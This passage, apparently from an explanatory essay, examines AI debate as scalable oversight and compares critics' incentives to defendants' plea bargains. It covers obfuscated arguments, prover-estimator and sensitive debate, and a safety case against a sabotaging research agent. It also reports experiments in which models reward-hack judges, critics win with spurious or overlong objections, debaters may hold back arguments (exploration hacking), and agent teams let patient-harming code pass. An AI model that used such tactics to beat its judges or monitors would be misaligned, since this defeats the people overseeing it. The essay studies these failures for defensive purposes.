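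*R* and *L* include only the checker's own gains and losses. Stopping might be sensible if errors caused no other losses. But if each error also makes other people lose 10,000, checking an answer from the better system would save them 50 on average at a cost of 1, and the checker would still have no reason to do it.

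## How AI debate depends on an objection, and what objecting costs

A blockchain checker stops when checking costs more than it earns. AI debate gives the critic a stronger motive, because the critic loses whenever the other side's claim stands. How much this motive helps depends on what the critic has to do to win.

### Cross-examination, step by step

In February 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out cross-examination for yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer in small logical steps. Each step is a gate, which takes in two bits (zeros or ones) and puts out one. An AND gate, for example, puts out 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The first debater claims that the final answer is 0, and the critic claims that it is 1. They then proceed as follows:

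1. The first debater writes down the output of every gate.
2. The critic either accepts the whole list or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the critic's choice, the output written for that gate and its two inputs, and checks that gate alone.

The critic wins if the gate is wrong, or if the critic points out that the first debater's list ends in a 1. Otherwise, the first debater wins.

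Identifying one gate in a computation of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) gates takes 20 bits. The judge also reads that gate's output and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. Doubling the size of the computation adds only one bit, so about a billion gates would take 33. Debate query complexity is the paper's term for the smallest number of bits that always lets a judge decide correctly. It is at most log₂(number of gates) + 3, because cross-examination requires no more than that. There is little room for improvement, because if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, no judge can manage with fewer than log₂ *n*. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read hardly helps.

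Cross-examination can also shorten debates in which the judge has a lot of work to do. The first debater writes out the judge's calculation, the critic points to a fault in it, and the judge checks only the alleged fault. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that whenever debate can settle a question efficiently, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits.

The 23 bits measure only the judge's effort, however, and the critic may have to check all 1,048,576 gates. The proof assumes "all-powerful" debaters, so an honest critic always finds the error. The paper lists the case of debaters with limited computing power among its open problems.

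If the critic finds the wrong gate in only 70 per cent of false computations and accepts the rest, the judge accepts 30 per cent of false claims, however carefully the judge reads. The critic would still be useful. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are false and the critic objects to none of the true ones. Then 150 of the 9,650 uncontested claims are false, or about 1.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all the claims. Mistaken objections do little harm here, because the judge checks the gate, sees that it is correct and rules for the first debater.

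### Would a debater settle?

A critic would face the same kind of choice as a defendant if accepting a claim cost it less than contesting the claim and losing. Let *q* be the chance that an objection succeeds. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing costs 1, and the designers charge 0.2 for the computing time an objection takes. On average, objecting then brings

*q* − (1 − *q*) − 0.2 = 2*q* − 1.2

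In classic debate, Buhl and colleagues explain, a debater loses if it can't identify a flaw in its opponent's argument. Staying silent therefore scores −1, and objecting is better whenever *q* is above 10 per cent. Without the penalty for computing time, objecting would be better at any chance of success.

An optional critic has much less reason to object. If an AI system that reviews code scored 0 for making no comment, it would gain by objecting only if *q* exceeded 60 per cent. A critic with an even chance of proving a flaw would therefore object in the debate but not in the code review.

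Plea bargains are possible because both sides can gain from them. In a strict win-or-lose game, whatever one debater gains the other loses, so no compromise can leave both better off. But one can if arguing itself lowers both debaters' scores. For example, if each debater loses 0.2 points by arguing and has an even chance of winning, both expect to score −0.2, so both would prefer a draw worth 0 if the rules allowed one.

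Changes to the scoring can also make silence more attractive:

| Scoring rule | Objecting pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| Silence loses | 10% |
| Silence loses, and the critic keeps half of its opponent's score as well as its own | 20% |
| Silence loses, and a failed objection costs an extra 1 | 40% |
| Silence loses, and the charge for arguing is 1 instead of 0.2 | 50% |
| Silence is free | 60% |

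A critic who objects and fails loses more than one who keeps quiet, and this extra loss works like a trial penalty. Designers might still want this penalty, to stop critics from wasting the judge's time with hopeless objections.

Penalties for length have a practical purpose too. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described a problem they had met in debates that continue by picking one disputed point after another. A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached a point simple enough for the judge. They therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither will do so, the debate ends. But small penalties add up over many rounds. Narrowing a million steps down to one by halving takes 20 rounds, so a critic that gave up 0.05 each time would lose 1 in total, which raises the threshold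 from 10 per cent to 50.

Shared rewards might arise if a company scored a coding system and the critic that reviews it partly on how much work they finished together. With a half share in the other system's score, the critic still objects when its chance of success is fairly low. With a 90 per cent share, the chance it needs rises to 100 per cent, so it never gains by objecting.

A strict win-or-lose score therefore removes most of the motive to settle, as long as the designers don't add these other terms. But it doesn't help the critic find the flaw.

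### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion of such an argument was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error.

Their simplest illustration is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. It is extremely hard to factor, but quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal that its factors are 7 and 13.

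The honest debater runs such a test and says RSA-2048 is not prime. The dishonest one says it is prime and makes two supporting claims: the number has no prime factor below some value *X*, and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. A debater that could always tell which range held a factor could keep splitting the range and eventually factor the number.

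Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so failing to point to one proves little. A general recipe worried them more. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks any statement *A* that is about equally likely to be true or false, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is wrong, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true, but the debater doesn't need to know which. It can then split each claim in the same way, which gives four claims with one error among them. After ten rounds of splitting, one of 1,024 claims is false.

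If an argument has, say, 1,000 steps and the critic has enough computing time to check 50 of them, its chance of finding the false step is 5 per cent. If staying silent means losing and objecting carries a penalty of 0.2, objecting is worthwhile only when that chance is above 10 per cent. The critic therefore does better to concede to an argument it has identified as wrong. Without the penalty it would make its 50 checks but still lose 95 times in 100.

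The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones can be as long as dishonest ones. In both cases the judge sees a complicated chain of steps, which one debater says is sound and the other says must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so are nearly all the steps in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest physics arguments and found that the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about individual steps to reach the right verdict. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

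The rule for breaking a deadlock can favor the wrong debater. If the critic loses when it can't find the flaw, the first debater can win with an obfuscated argument. But the critic can defeat a true argument with an empty complaint if the first debater loses whenever the critic insists that there is a flaw somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, but they had studied only a small set and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors. They were less sure how much the tactic helps in free-form debate, where a dishonest debater can already use ambiguity and change the subject. The mathematical version doesn't depend on these results, and it shows that a critic with limited computing power can lose a debate despite knowing the right answer.

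They concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. Random checking would do so if the argument is short, or if it would take many errors to overturn the conclusion. For example, if 20 of the 1,000 steps were false, 50 random checks would find at least one of them nearly two-thirds of the time.

### Writing out the whole argument

The first reply is to make sure that the critic has the resources to check everything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers an AI system that drafts a contract. One wrong passage can be expensive (misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars), but paying experts to read every draft in full during training would cost too much. Under the paper's method, people judge only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract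 is.

The honest debater needs only polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Earlier theory had allowed it exponential time, which is infeasible for any real system. For some problems, the debaters' work is close to that of doing the computation itself, growing in proportion to *T* log *T* for a computation of *T* steps. The proof guarantees that the honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

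In return, the first debater has to write out all of its reasoning in steps that a person could judge. In the earlier example, this amounts to requiring a critic that can make 1,000 checks instead of 50. Such a critic will find the false step, as long as it can predict how a person would judge each step.

Barnes and Christiano had already seen a drawback to relying on this. If there is enough computing time to check every step, an elaborate debate is unnecessary, because the debaters can write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate a human judge can read them all. Doubly-efficient debate still reduces the number of questions that real people must answer, but it can't handle an argument that is too long to write down.

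Arguments too long for a person to check in full may be common. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that reasoning can be short in a form an AI system can follow but impossibly long in a form a person can judge. If each claim rests on ten simpler ones, and it takes six levels to reach claims a person can assess, the bottom level has a million claims. For a large piece of software, the first debater would have to document how and why every part works before the critic asked about any of it.

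### Estimating instead of locating the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, first presented in 2025, that again uses arguments the debaters only partly write out, but no longer requires the critic to find the error. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and says whether the figure is too high or too low. The debaters repeat these steps on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer.

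The prover scores points in each round by correctly predicting how the estimator's figures will turn out to be wrong. It can show that they are inconsistent between one round and the next or, at the end, that they disagree with the human judge. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

In the prime-number example, the prover claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. (If the number is a product of two primes, searching up to its square root is enough, so exactly one range contains a factor.) The estimator has run a quick test that shows the number is not prime. It can answer that each range is 90 per cent likely to be empty but that they are not all empty. To score well, the prover has to find the range that contains the factor, where the estimate is badly wrong, but it has no information about which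 range that is either. If it picks a range at random, that range is probably empty, and the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. When the prover divides that range into ten again, the new estimates are off by only about one point, so the prover gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

The estimator must give a figure for every subclaim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In legal terms, the burden of proof has moved to the side making the claim.

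This makes it harder to defend some true claims, because the estimator can attack an argument by casting a little doubt on many steps at once. The prover therefore needs a stable argument. Suppose each subclaim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, and the errors may combine in the most damaging way. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion then has at most a chance *ρε* of being wrong.

If a conclusion needs all 1,000 of its steps, *ρ* is 1,000. Each step can be 99.9 per cent likely to be true and the conclusion still certainly false, if exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which. If a conclusion rests on a majority of studies and two-thirds of them support it, *ρ* is only 4. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies.

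An unstable argument for a false claim still loses, on average. But an honest prover can also lose if it has no stable way to make its case, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are a difficulty because a single false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit mathematical subclaims as proofs for a computer to check, and use the estimates for claims that rest on accumulated evidence.

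There are several other limits:

- The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.
- The estimator has to adapt to the prover's strategy. In training, this means updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.
- The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. Ordinary training would have to find such an estimator some other way.
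- The estimator's work may grow very fast with the number of subclaims. The proof's upper bound includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* here is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem that was caused by the original definition of stability. The three researchers who fixed the error have also designed a simpler method.

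### Checking a random part

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which the three wrote with Brown-Cohen, sets out their method. The critic first works out *ρ*, the argument's sensitivity to errors, and wins at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the critic chooses a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most to the conclusion. The first debater has to defend that subclaim in the same way, and the process repeats until it reaches a question that a person can answer. The critic doesn't have to locate the flaw or estimate probabilities.

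Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 published papers support an assumption, and that a majority is enough to justify it. If the assumption lacks a majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of picking a false claim. After ten independent picks, it has about a 94 per cent chance of having found at least one. But if the first debater had cited only 50 papers as support, one false claim would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under this method, the critic can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

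With several levels of argument, the critic has to pick a false subclaim at each one. With *d* levels, its chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least 1/*ρᵈ*. If *ρ* is 4 and there are three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give it a 95 per cent chance. That is a lot of debates, but far fewer than the 970,299 questions at the bottom if every level has 99 subclaims.

The method improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee covers each individual question instead of the average. It also makes honesty the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

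The paper also proves that no method can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for answers. In the example with *ρ* equal to 4 and three levels, being right 95 per cent of the time takes at least 58 questions. The protocol is optimal in this sense for each argument, up to a constant factor and the extra questions needed for greater certainty. The lower bound assumes that every question at the bottom is different, since one answer could otherwise settle many of them.

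If the conclusion of the argument with one false step in 1,000 depends on every step, *ρ* is 1,000 and the critic wins by pointing this out. An honest debater with a correct 1,000-step argument of the same form would lose in the same way. The method guards against false arguments of this form by excluding every argument of this form, so it can't distinguish the correct ones from the false ones.

All these methods still need a capable opponent that is trying to win. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that two AI models will have equal abilities and that one will be truthful, and they develop proofs that need no second debater.

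### What a safety case would require

Even a perfect set of rules would not show that a particular AI system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their argument needs four things to be true:

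1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers nearly all the time.
3. The agent stays that way once the company starts using it.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if a debater holds back arguments that would have won. Training can only reinforce behaviour that a system tries, so a system could avoid learning something by never trying it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater that never uses certain good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to know about them. A win-or-lose score would not prevent this, since the debater is already giving up reward. Among other tests, Buhl and colleagues propose training one debater further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's score hardly drops, that is some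 evidence that it was not holding back, but they had no reliable way to rule the problem out.

The second claim requires rules that defeat obfuscated arguments, and the sketch proposes prover-estimator debate as a possible way to do this. The people who judge the final questions must also be right often enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a debater could learn to exploit a consistent bias. A dishonest prover might use the same word in different senses in separate subclaims. A judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice, and prover-estimator debate has no protection against this. Some research knowledge, such as a sense of which experiments are promising, may come from long experience that nobody can set out as a chain of reasons.

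The third claim matters because no human judges the debates once the models are in use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people would trust the first model's output as long as the second did not point out a flaw. How readily the second model objects then depends on what it learned in training. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training the agent, with the same rewards, while the company uses it.

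They meet the fourth requirement by limiting what the agent can do. It would work in an offline datacentre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and developers would reset everything after each run. The company would use the agent's final paper only if it passed a series of debates. If each debate independently had a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious error, five debates would all miss it about once in 400 cases. But the same critic is likely to miss the same well-hidden flaw each time, so the real chance could be much closer to 30 per cent.

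The sketch covers only low-stakes settings, where serious harm would require many bad actions. Even there, Buhl and colleagues judged the argument "not strong with current techniques".

### Which of the defendants' reasons apply to debaters?

**Fear of punishment** mostly doesn't apply to AI debate. A defendant may get decades more for losing at trial than for pleading guilty. Under a strict win-or-lose rule, a critic that loses an argument is hardly worse off than one that said nothing, and nobody offers it a smaller loss for staying silent. Designers can recreate the problem by penalising failed objections or by leaving the critic free not to object, but these scoring choices are much easier to change than criminal sentences.

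**Detention** is partly like a penalty for the length of a debate, because both hurt even the side that is right when a dispute runs long. Waiting doesn't harm the critic itself, but the people who need the answer may grow impatient and end the debate early. If it ends before the critic reaches the flaw, the result is the same as if the critic had never objected.

**Overworked counsel** corresponds to a critic with a limited computing budget. A lawyer with hundreds of clients may have time only to read the file, and a critic with 50 checks can examine only a twentieth of a 1,000-step argument. More money helps in both cases, and developers can expand a computing budget more easily than a county can hire experienced lawyers. But the critic would need 900 checks to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single flaw hidden among 1,000 steps, and a problem like factoring RSA-2048 may require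 more computing than developers can obtain.

**Missing evidence** is the closest match, and it takes two forms. In the first, the critic can't see material that exists. A critic that reads an agent's final paper but not its experiment records is like a defence lawyer in a state where prosecutors can withhold police reports. Developers can fix this by giving the critic the records, and under the safety-case sketch, debates would cover the agent's actions as well as its paper.

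In the second form, the critic has all the information and still can't find the error. The sub-postmasters in the Horizon cases couldn't find the error either, but disclosure could have helped them because the Post Office and its supplier held the information they needed. The debater making an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it has nothing to disclose.

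## Whether AI critics object in experiments

Win-or-lose scoring gives an AI critic good reason to object to false claims, but only experiments can show whether the critic actually objects. Few experiments report all three facts needed to interpret their results: whether the critic was allowed to stay silent, how often it objected to false claims and to true ones, and whether the judge acted on sound objections.

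Early experiments usually gave each debater a side, so someone always had to oppose the wrong answer. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used AI debaters, and human judges chose the wrong answer in 22 per cent of sessions with one adviser and 12 per cent of debates. But even a debater with an assigned side can fail to object. In 26 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had not responded adequately to the other side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used weaker AI models as judges,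 had more mixed results.

### Critics that are free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic choose whether to agree with a solution. One AI model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the solution, said whether it agreed, and gave reasons. Both then argued further, and a weaker model ruled on whether the solution was correct.

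The experiment covered nearly 1,000 programming problems and 120 puzzles, all with hidden tests or answers. The paper's counts of critics' errors therefore give separate objection rates for wrong and correct solutions:

| Critic | Task | Wrong solutions it contested | Correct solutions it contested | Share wrong, all solutions | Share wrong, uncontested solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 78% | 1% | 38% | 12% |
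| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 49% | 3% | 39% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 47% | 4% | 32% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 73% | 5% | 26% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 63% | 16% | 35% | 19% |

These critics separated true from false better than the students in Dervan and Edkins's cheating experiment, and their silence was evidence that a solution was correct. But two of the five critics failed to object to more than half of the wrong solutions, and even when the best critic did not object, about one solution in 11 was wrong.

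The risk of losing doesn't explain why the critics didn't object. The instructions for the programming problems described a collaborative review. The critic would win by correctly agreeing or correctly objecting, and lose by accepting a faulty solution or objecting to one that the judge found correct. If the stakes are equal, such a critic should object whenever it thinks the solution is more likely wrong than right. Nobody trained the models on these rewards, though, so the rates only show how they behave when they read the rules.

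Most of the silence seems to have come from looking in the wrong place. In 85 to 100 per cent of the missed errors that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the critic had accepted the proposer's way of setting up the problem and checked the solution only on those terms. (Another AI model did this reviewing, and no human checked its labels.)

Critics who wrongly objected to code had often made a mistake while tracing the program by hand. One critic left out a line that lowers a counter and concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated its mistake. Wrong objections were rarer on the puzzles, perhaps because several worked examples make a false objection easy to expose.

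These rates also depend on a reliable answer key. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90 per cent of wrong solutions, compared with 30 per cent when they saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tasks and tests, and an automated review later flagged problems in 57 per cent of the tasks. One task was to list a series of dates, including both the first and the last day. There are ten such dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test passed only programs that returned nine. A critic that defended the correct program would have been scored as missing an error.

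### Whether the judge acts on the objection

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and no critic takes part. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages separate scores for recognising correct and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models, but produced no clear gain for the other two. The critics in the three pairs that gained were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-122B. For the Qwen pair, the gain fell from 14 points to about 7 when the judge received simpler instructions, because the judge then did better without a critic.

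The improvement came mainly from rejecting wrong solutions. With Gemini, the judge wrongly accepted 18.3 per cent of all solutions under consultancy and 8.3 per cent under debate. With gpt-oss, it wrongly accepted 13.5 per cent under both.

In one successful case, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure, in which certain sizes added up to a given total. When the judge had only the proposer's solution, it went through the sample inputs from the problem and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the program accepted totals that were too small. The judge worked out that a tree with three points needs a total of at least 5, saw that the program would accept 3, and rejected the program. The objection helped because checking a single input was easier than assessing the whole program.

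The gpt-oss judge had the same kind of help and didn't use it. One program gave the right answer for every input from 1 upwards, but for 0 it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic raised this case, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge then drew up a table in which it wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. It accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99 per cent.

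This judge may have relied on the exchange instead of checking the solution itself. In a sample of correct verdicts, it had done its own check in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. The judge in the smaller Qwen pair also checked less when a critic was present. The judges in the three successful pairs checked in at least 78 per cent of cases with or without a critic. But in both unsuccessful pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, so the experiment can't show how much each problem mattered.

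Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, judges who read only that message reached the same verdict as after the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Rebuttals added almost no benefit, and a full debate between Opus models cost about $1.55 per puzzle, compared with $0.76 for a single critique. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, suggest that rebuttals may be of no use, or that today's models may not yet be able to use them well.

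A better judge also needs a critic less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with a model as strong as the debaters, the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3.3. The debate verdicts hardly changed, but the new judge did much better than the old one when neither had a critic.

### Human judges and weaker AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters could not stay silent. The researchers assigned one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a true statement about a scientific or technological development and another copy a false one, and each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words. This design guaranteed an objection to every false statement, so the experiment tests only what judges do with the objections.

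Five experiments involved 507 people in total. In the main comparison, 41.3 per cent of judges chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. A single adviser produced no improvement. The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the wider topic, so the comparison tests whether people can correct themselves. Many did, but about 42 per cent still chose the false statement after reading three statements against it.

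AI judges started with more knowledge than the human judges and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. Most other settings showed no gain comparable to that of the human judges. This doesn't contradict Elasky and colleagues, because their AI judges benefited on problems where they could trace a program or compare a grid, whereas a judge reading about supersonic aircraft can rely only on what the debaters say and what it remembers.

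Using groups of judges helps somewhat. When people's votes were weighted by confidence or a similar measure, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussion was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did, even when the correct minority was more confident. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

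Giving a judge a limited power to verify facts can make it err more often. In a small experiment, Llama models debated 106 questions about imaginary countries, with one side arguing for a false answer. The judge couldn't read the descriptions of the countries, but it could ask a model that had read them whether the text supported a statement. The false side won 6 of 318 debates before the larger of two judges when the judge could ask no questions, and about 30 when it could ask two. The smaller judge's error rate rose from 18.6 to 26.1 per cent.

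In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, and the answer was "no", which made a sound argument look false. Other judges confirmed a fact that was true but irrelevant and ruled for the side that had mentioned it. The larger judge made no mistakes when it was allowed 20 questions, though this was tested in only 39 debates. The harm seems to come from checking one or two points and giving them too much weight.

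### What training does to objections

The critics in these experiments followed instructions. A critic trained to win might object more often, including to claims that are true.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to please its judge without doing the task better. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes were to accept it, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

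Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but both were scored the same way. A critic lowered its own score if it persuaded the judge to accept a correct solution, so training pushed it towards objecting whether or not anything was wrong.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, even as the judge gave it higher scores. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. A solver trained on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent. The critic raised the peak modestly, but the stability matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

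The benefit depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, which left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. They think debate training probably leads to manipulation of the judge by default. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

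Kenton and colleagues tracked the solver's accuracy, the rewards and how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, but not how often the critic objected. A critic that attacks everything would object to close to 100 per cent of claims, whether true or false. The judge would then learn nothing from the fact that the critic objected, and the outcome would depend entirely on whether the judge could tell a good objection from a bad one.

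This may help explain why rebuttals were useful here. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the solver answer the critique offset this. Elasky and colleagues found almost no value in rebuttals, but their critics seldom attacked correct solutions, so there were few false objections for a reply to expose.

All of these debates let the models argue in ordinary prose. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) also examines this kind of debate. Prover-estimator debate has stricter rules, and its critic, the estimator, can't stay silent.

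Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, to play this game on questions about long passages of text. Larger models ruled on the final subclaims, and the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to those rulings. Following the theory, Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover only in every fifth round.

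In practice the estimator did not adapt well enough. The models learned strategies that exploited its weaknesses, or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that rules can make honesty the best strategy without ensuring that models will learn it in training. They argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure. They may be right, but a model with one billion parameters is a poor guide to what much larger ones can learn, so the result is only weak evidence that the method can't work. It is good evidence that the theory's guarantee doesn't automatically hold in practice.

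The experiment also has no objection rate, because the estimator was supposed to rate every subclaim. In a comparison run without training, however, it sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and these missing answers appeared as zeros. The score was the squared distance between the estimate and the truth, so the missing answers counted as perfect estimates.

### Critics that work alone

AI critics can also review work without an opposing debater, and they do very well when the error is in plain view. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI overseers that could accept or reject work that sometimes contained a planted error. A review showing the problem was always on the screen. The overseers caught more than 99 per cent of the errors, and 98 per cent of those rejections named the right fault. But some models also rejected correct work more often when they saw a more detailed record of how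 it was done. In one comparison, the false alarm rate rose by 21 percentage points.

Where interruptions do little harm, false alarms matter less, and a supervisor can reasonably object on slight suspicion. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested supervisors that watched AI agents and could intervene. Of 87 runs, 25 would have succeeded without help. Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened in two of those 25, and GPT-6 Luna in eight. These needless interventions did at most 0.8 points of damage on average on the benchmark's scale, while Gemini's interventions as a whole prevented a net 29.1 points of damage per run.

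A model may also fail to report a problem because its task doesn't seem to require it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a narrow task leave out safety-critical signals that they would otherwise report. But a critic added to look for omissions wrongly flagged an omission in 12 per cent of cases where there was no signal to report.

### Agents in teams

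Dividing work among several AI agents narrows each one's task in a similar way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. In each team, a manager split the job into eight parts for eight coders, who couldn't contact one another. None of them had a duty to object.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so no program could meet both goals and the agents had to decide which one to give up.

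Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's behaviour alone or in one team therefore poorly predicts its behaviour in another team.

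Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Agents that noticed harm sometimes ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job.

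Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did. Among runs with the same record on testing, the gap is 18 points. It falls to 17 after also accounting for whether anyone noticed the harm, and to 4 after accounting for whether anyone tried to fix it. The largest drop therefore comes at the last step, after an agent has had the chance to notice the problem. However, the size of each drop depends on the order of the steps, and this kind of analysis can't prove causation. The same behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task, where the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

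An agent that sees a fault and lets it pass resembles a defendant who pleads guilty to a charge they know is false, but the agent faced no punishment for speaking up. It let the fault pass because it was keeping to its assigned part of the work. Developers often want this, since an agent that rewrites other agents' files whenever it disagrees can also cause harm.

More opportunities to object did not reliably help. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis task, but not consistently across models and tasks. Review by fellow coders, separate reviewers or the manager didn't close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. On the sepsis task, requiring coders to report every safety concern to the manager, which is close to a formal duty to object, also failed. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible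 for safety did no better.

Teams did best when one coder was named safety lead, with authority to change any file, and the manager published a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together, these measures brought teams close to the level of single agents in nearly every case. Either measure alone helped less consistently. The document had little effect on how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

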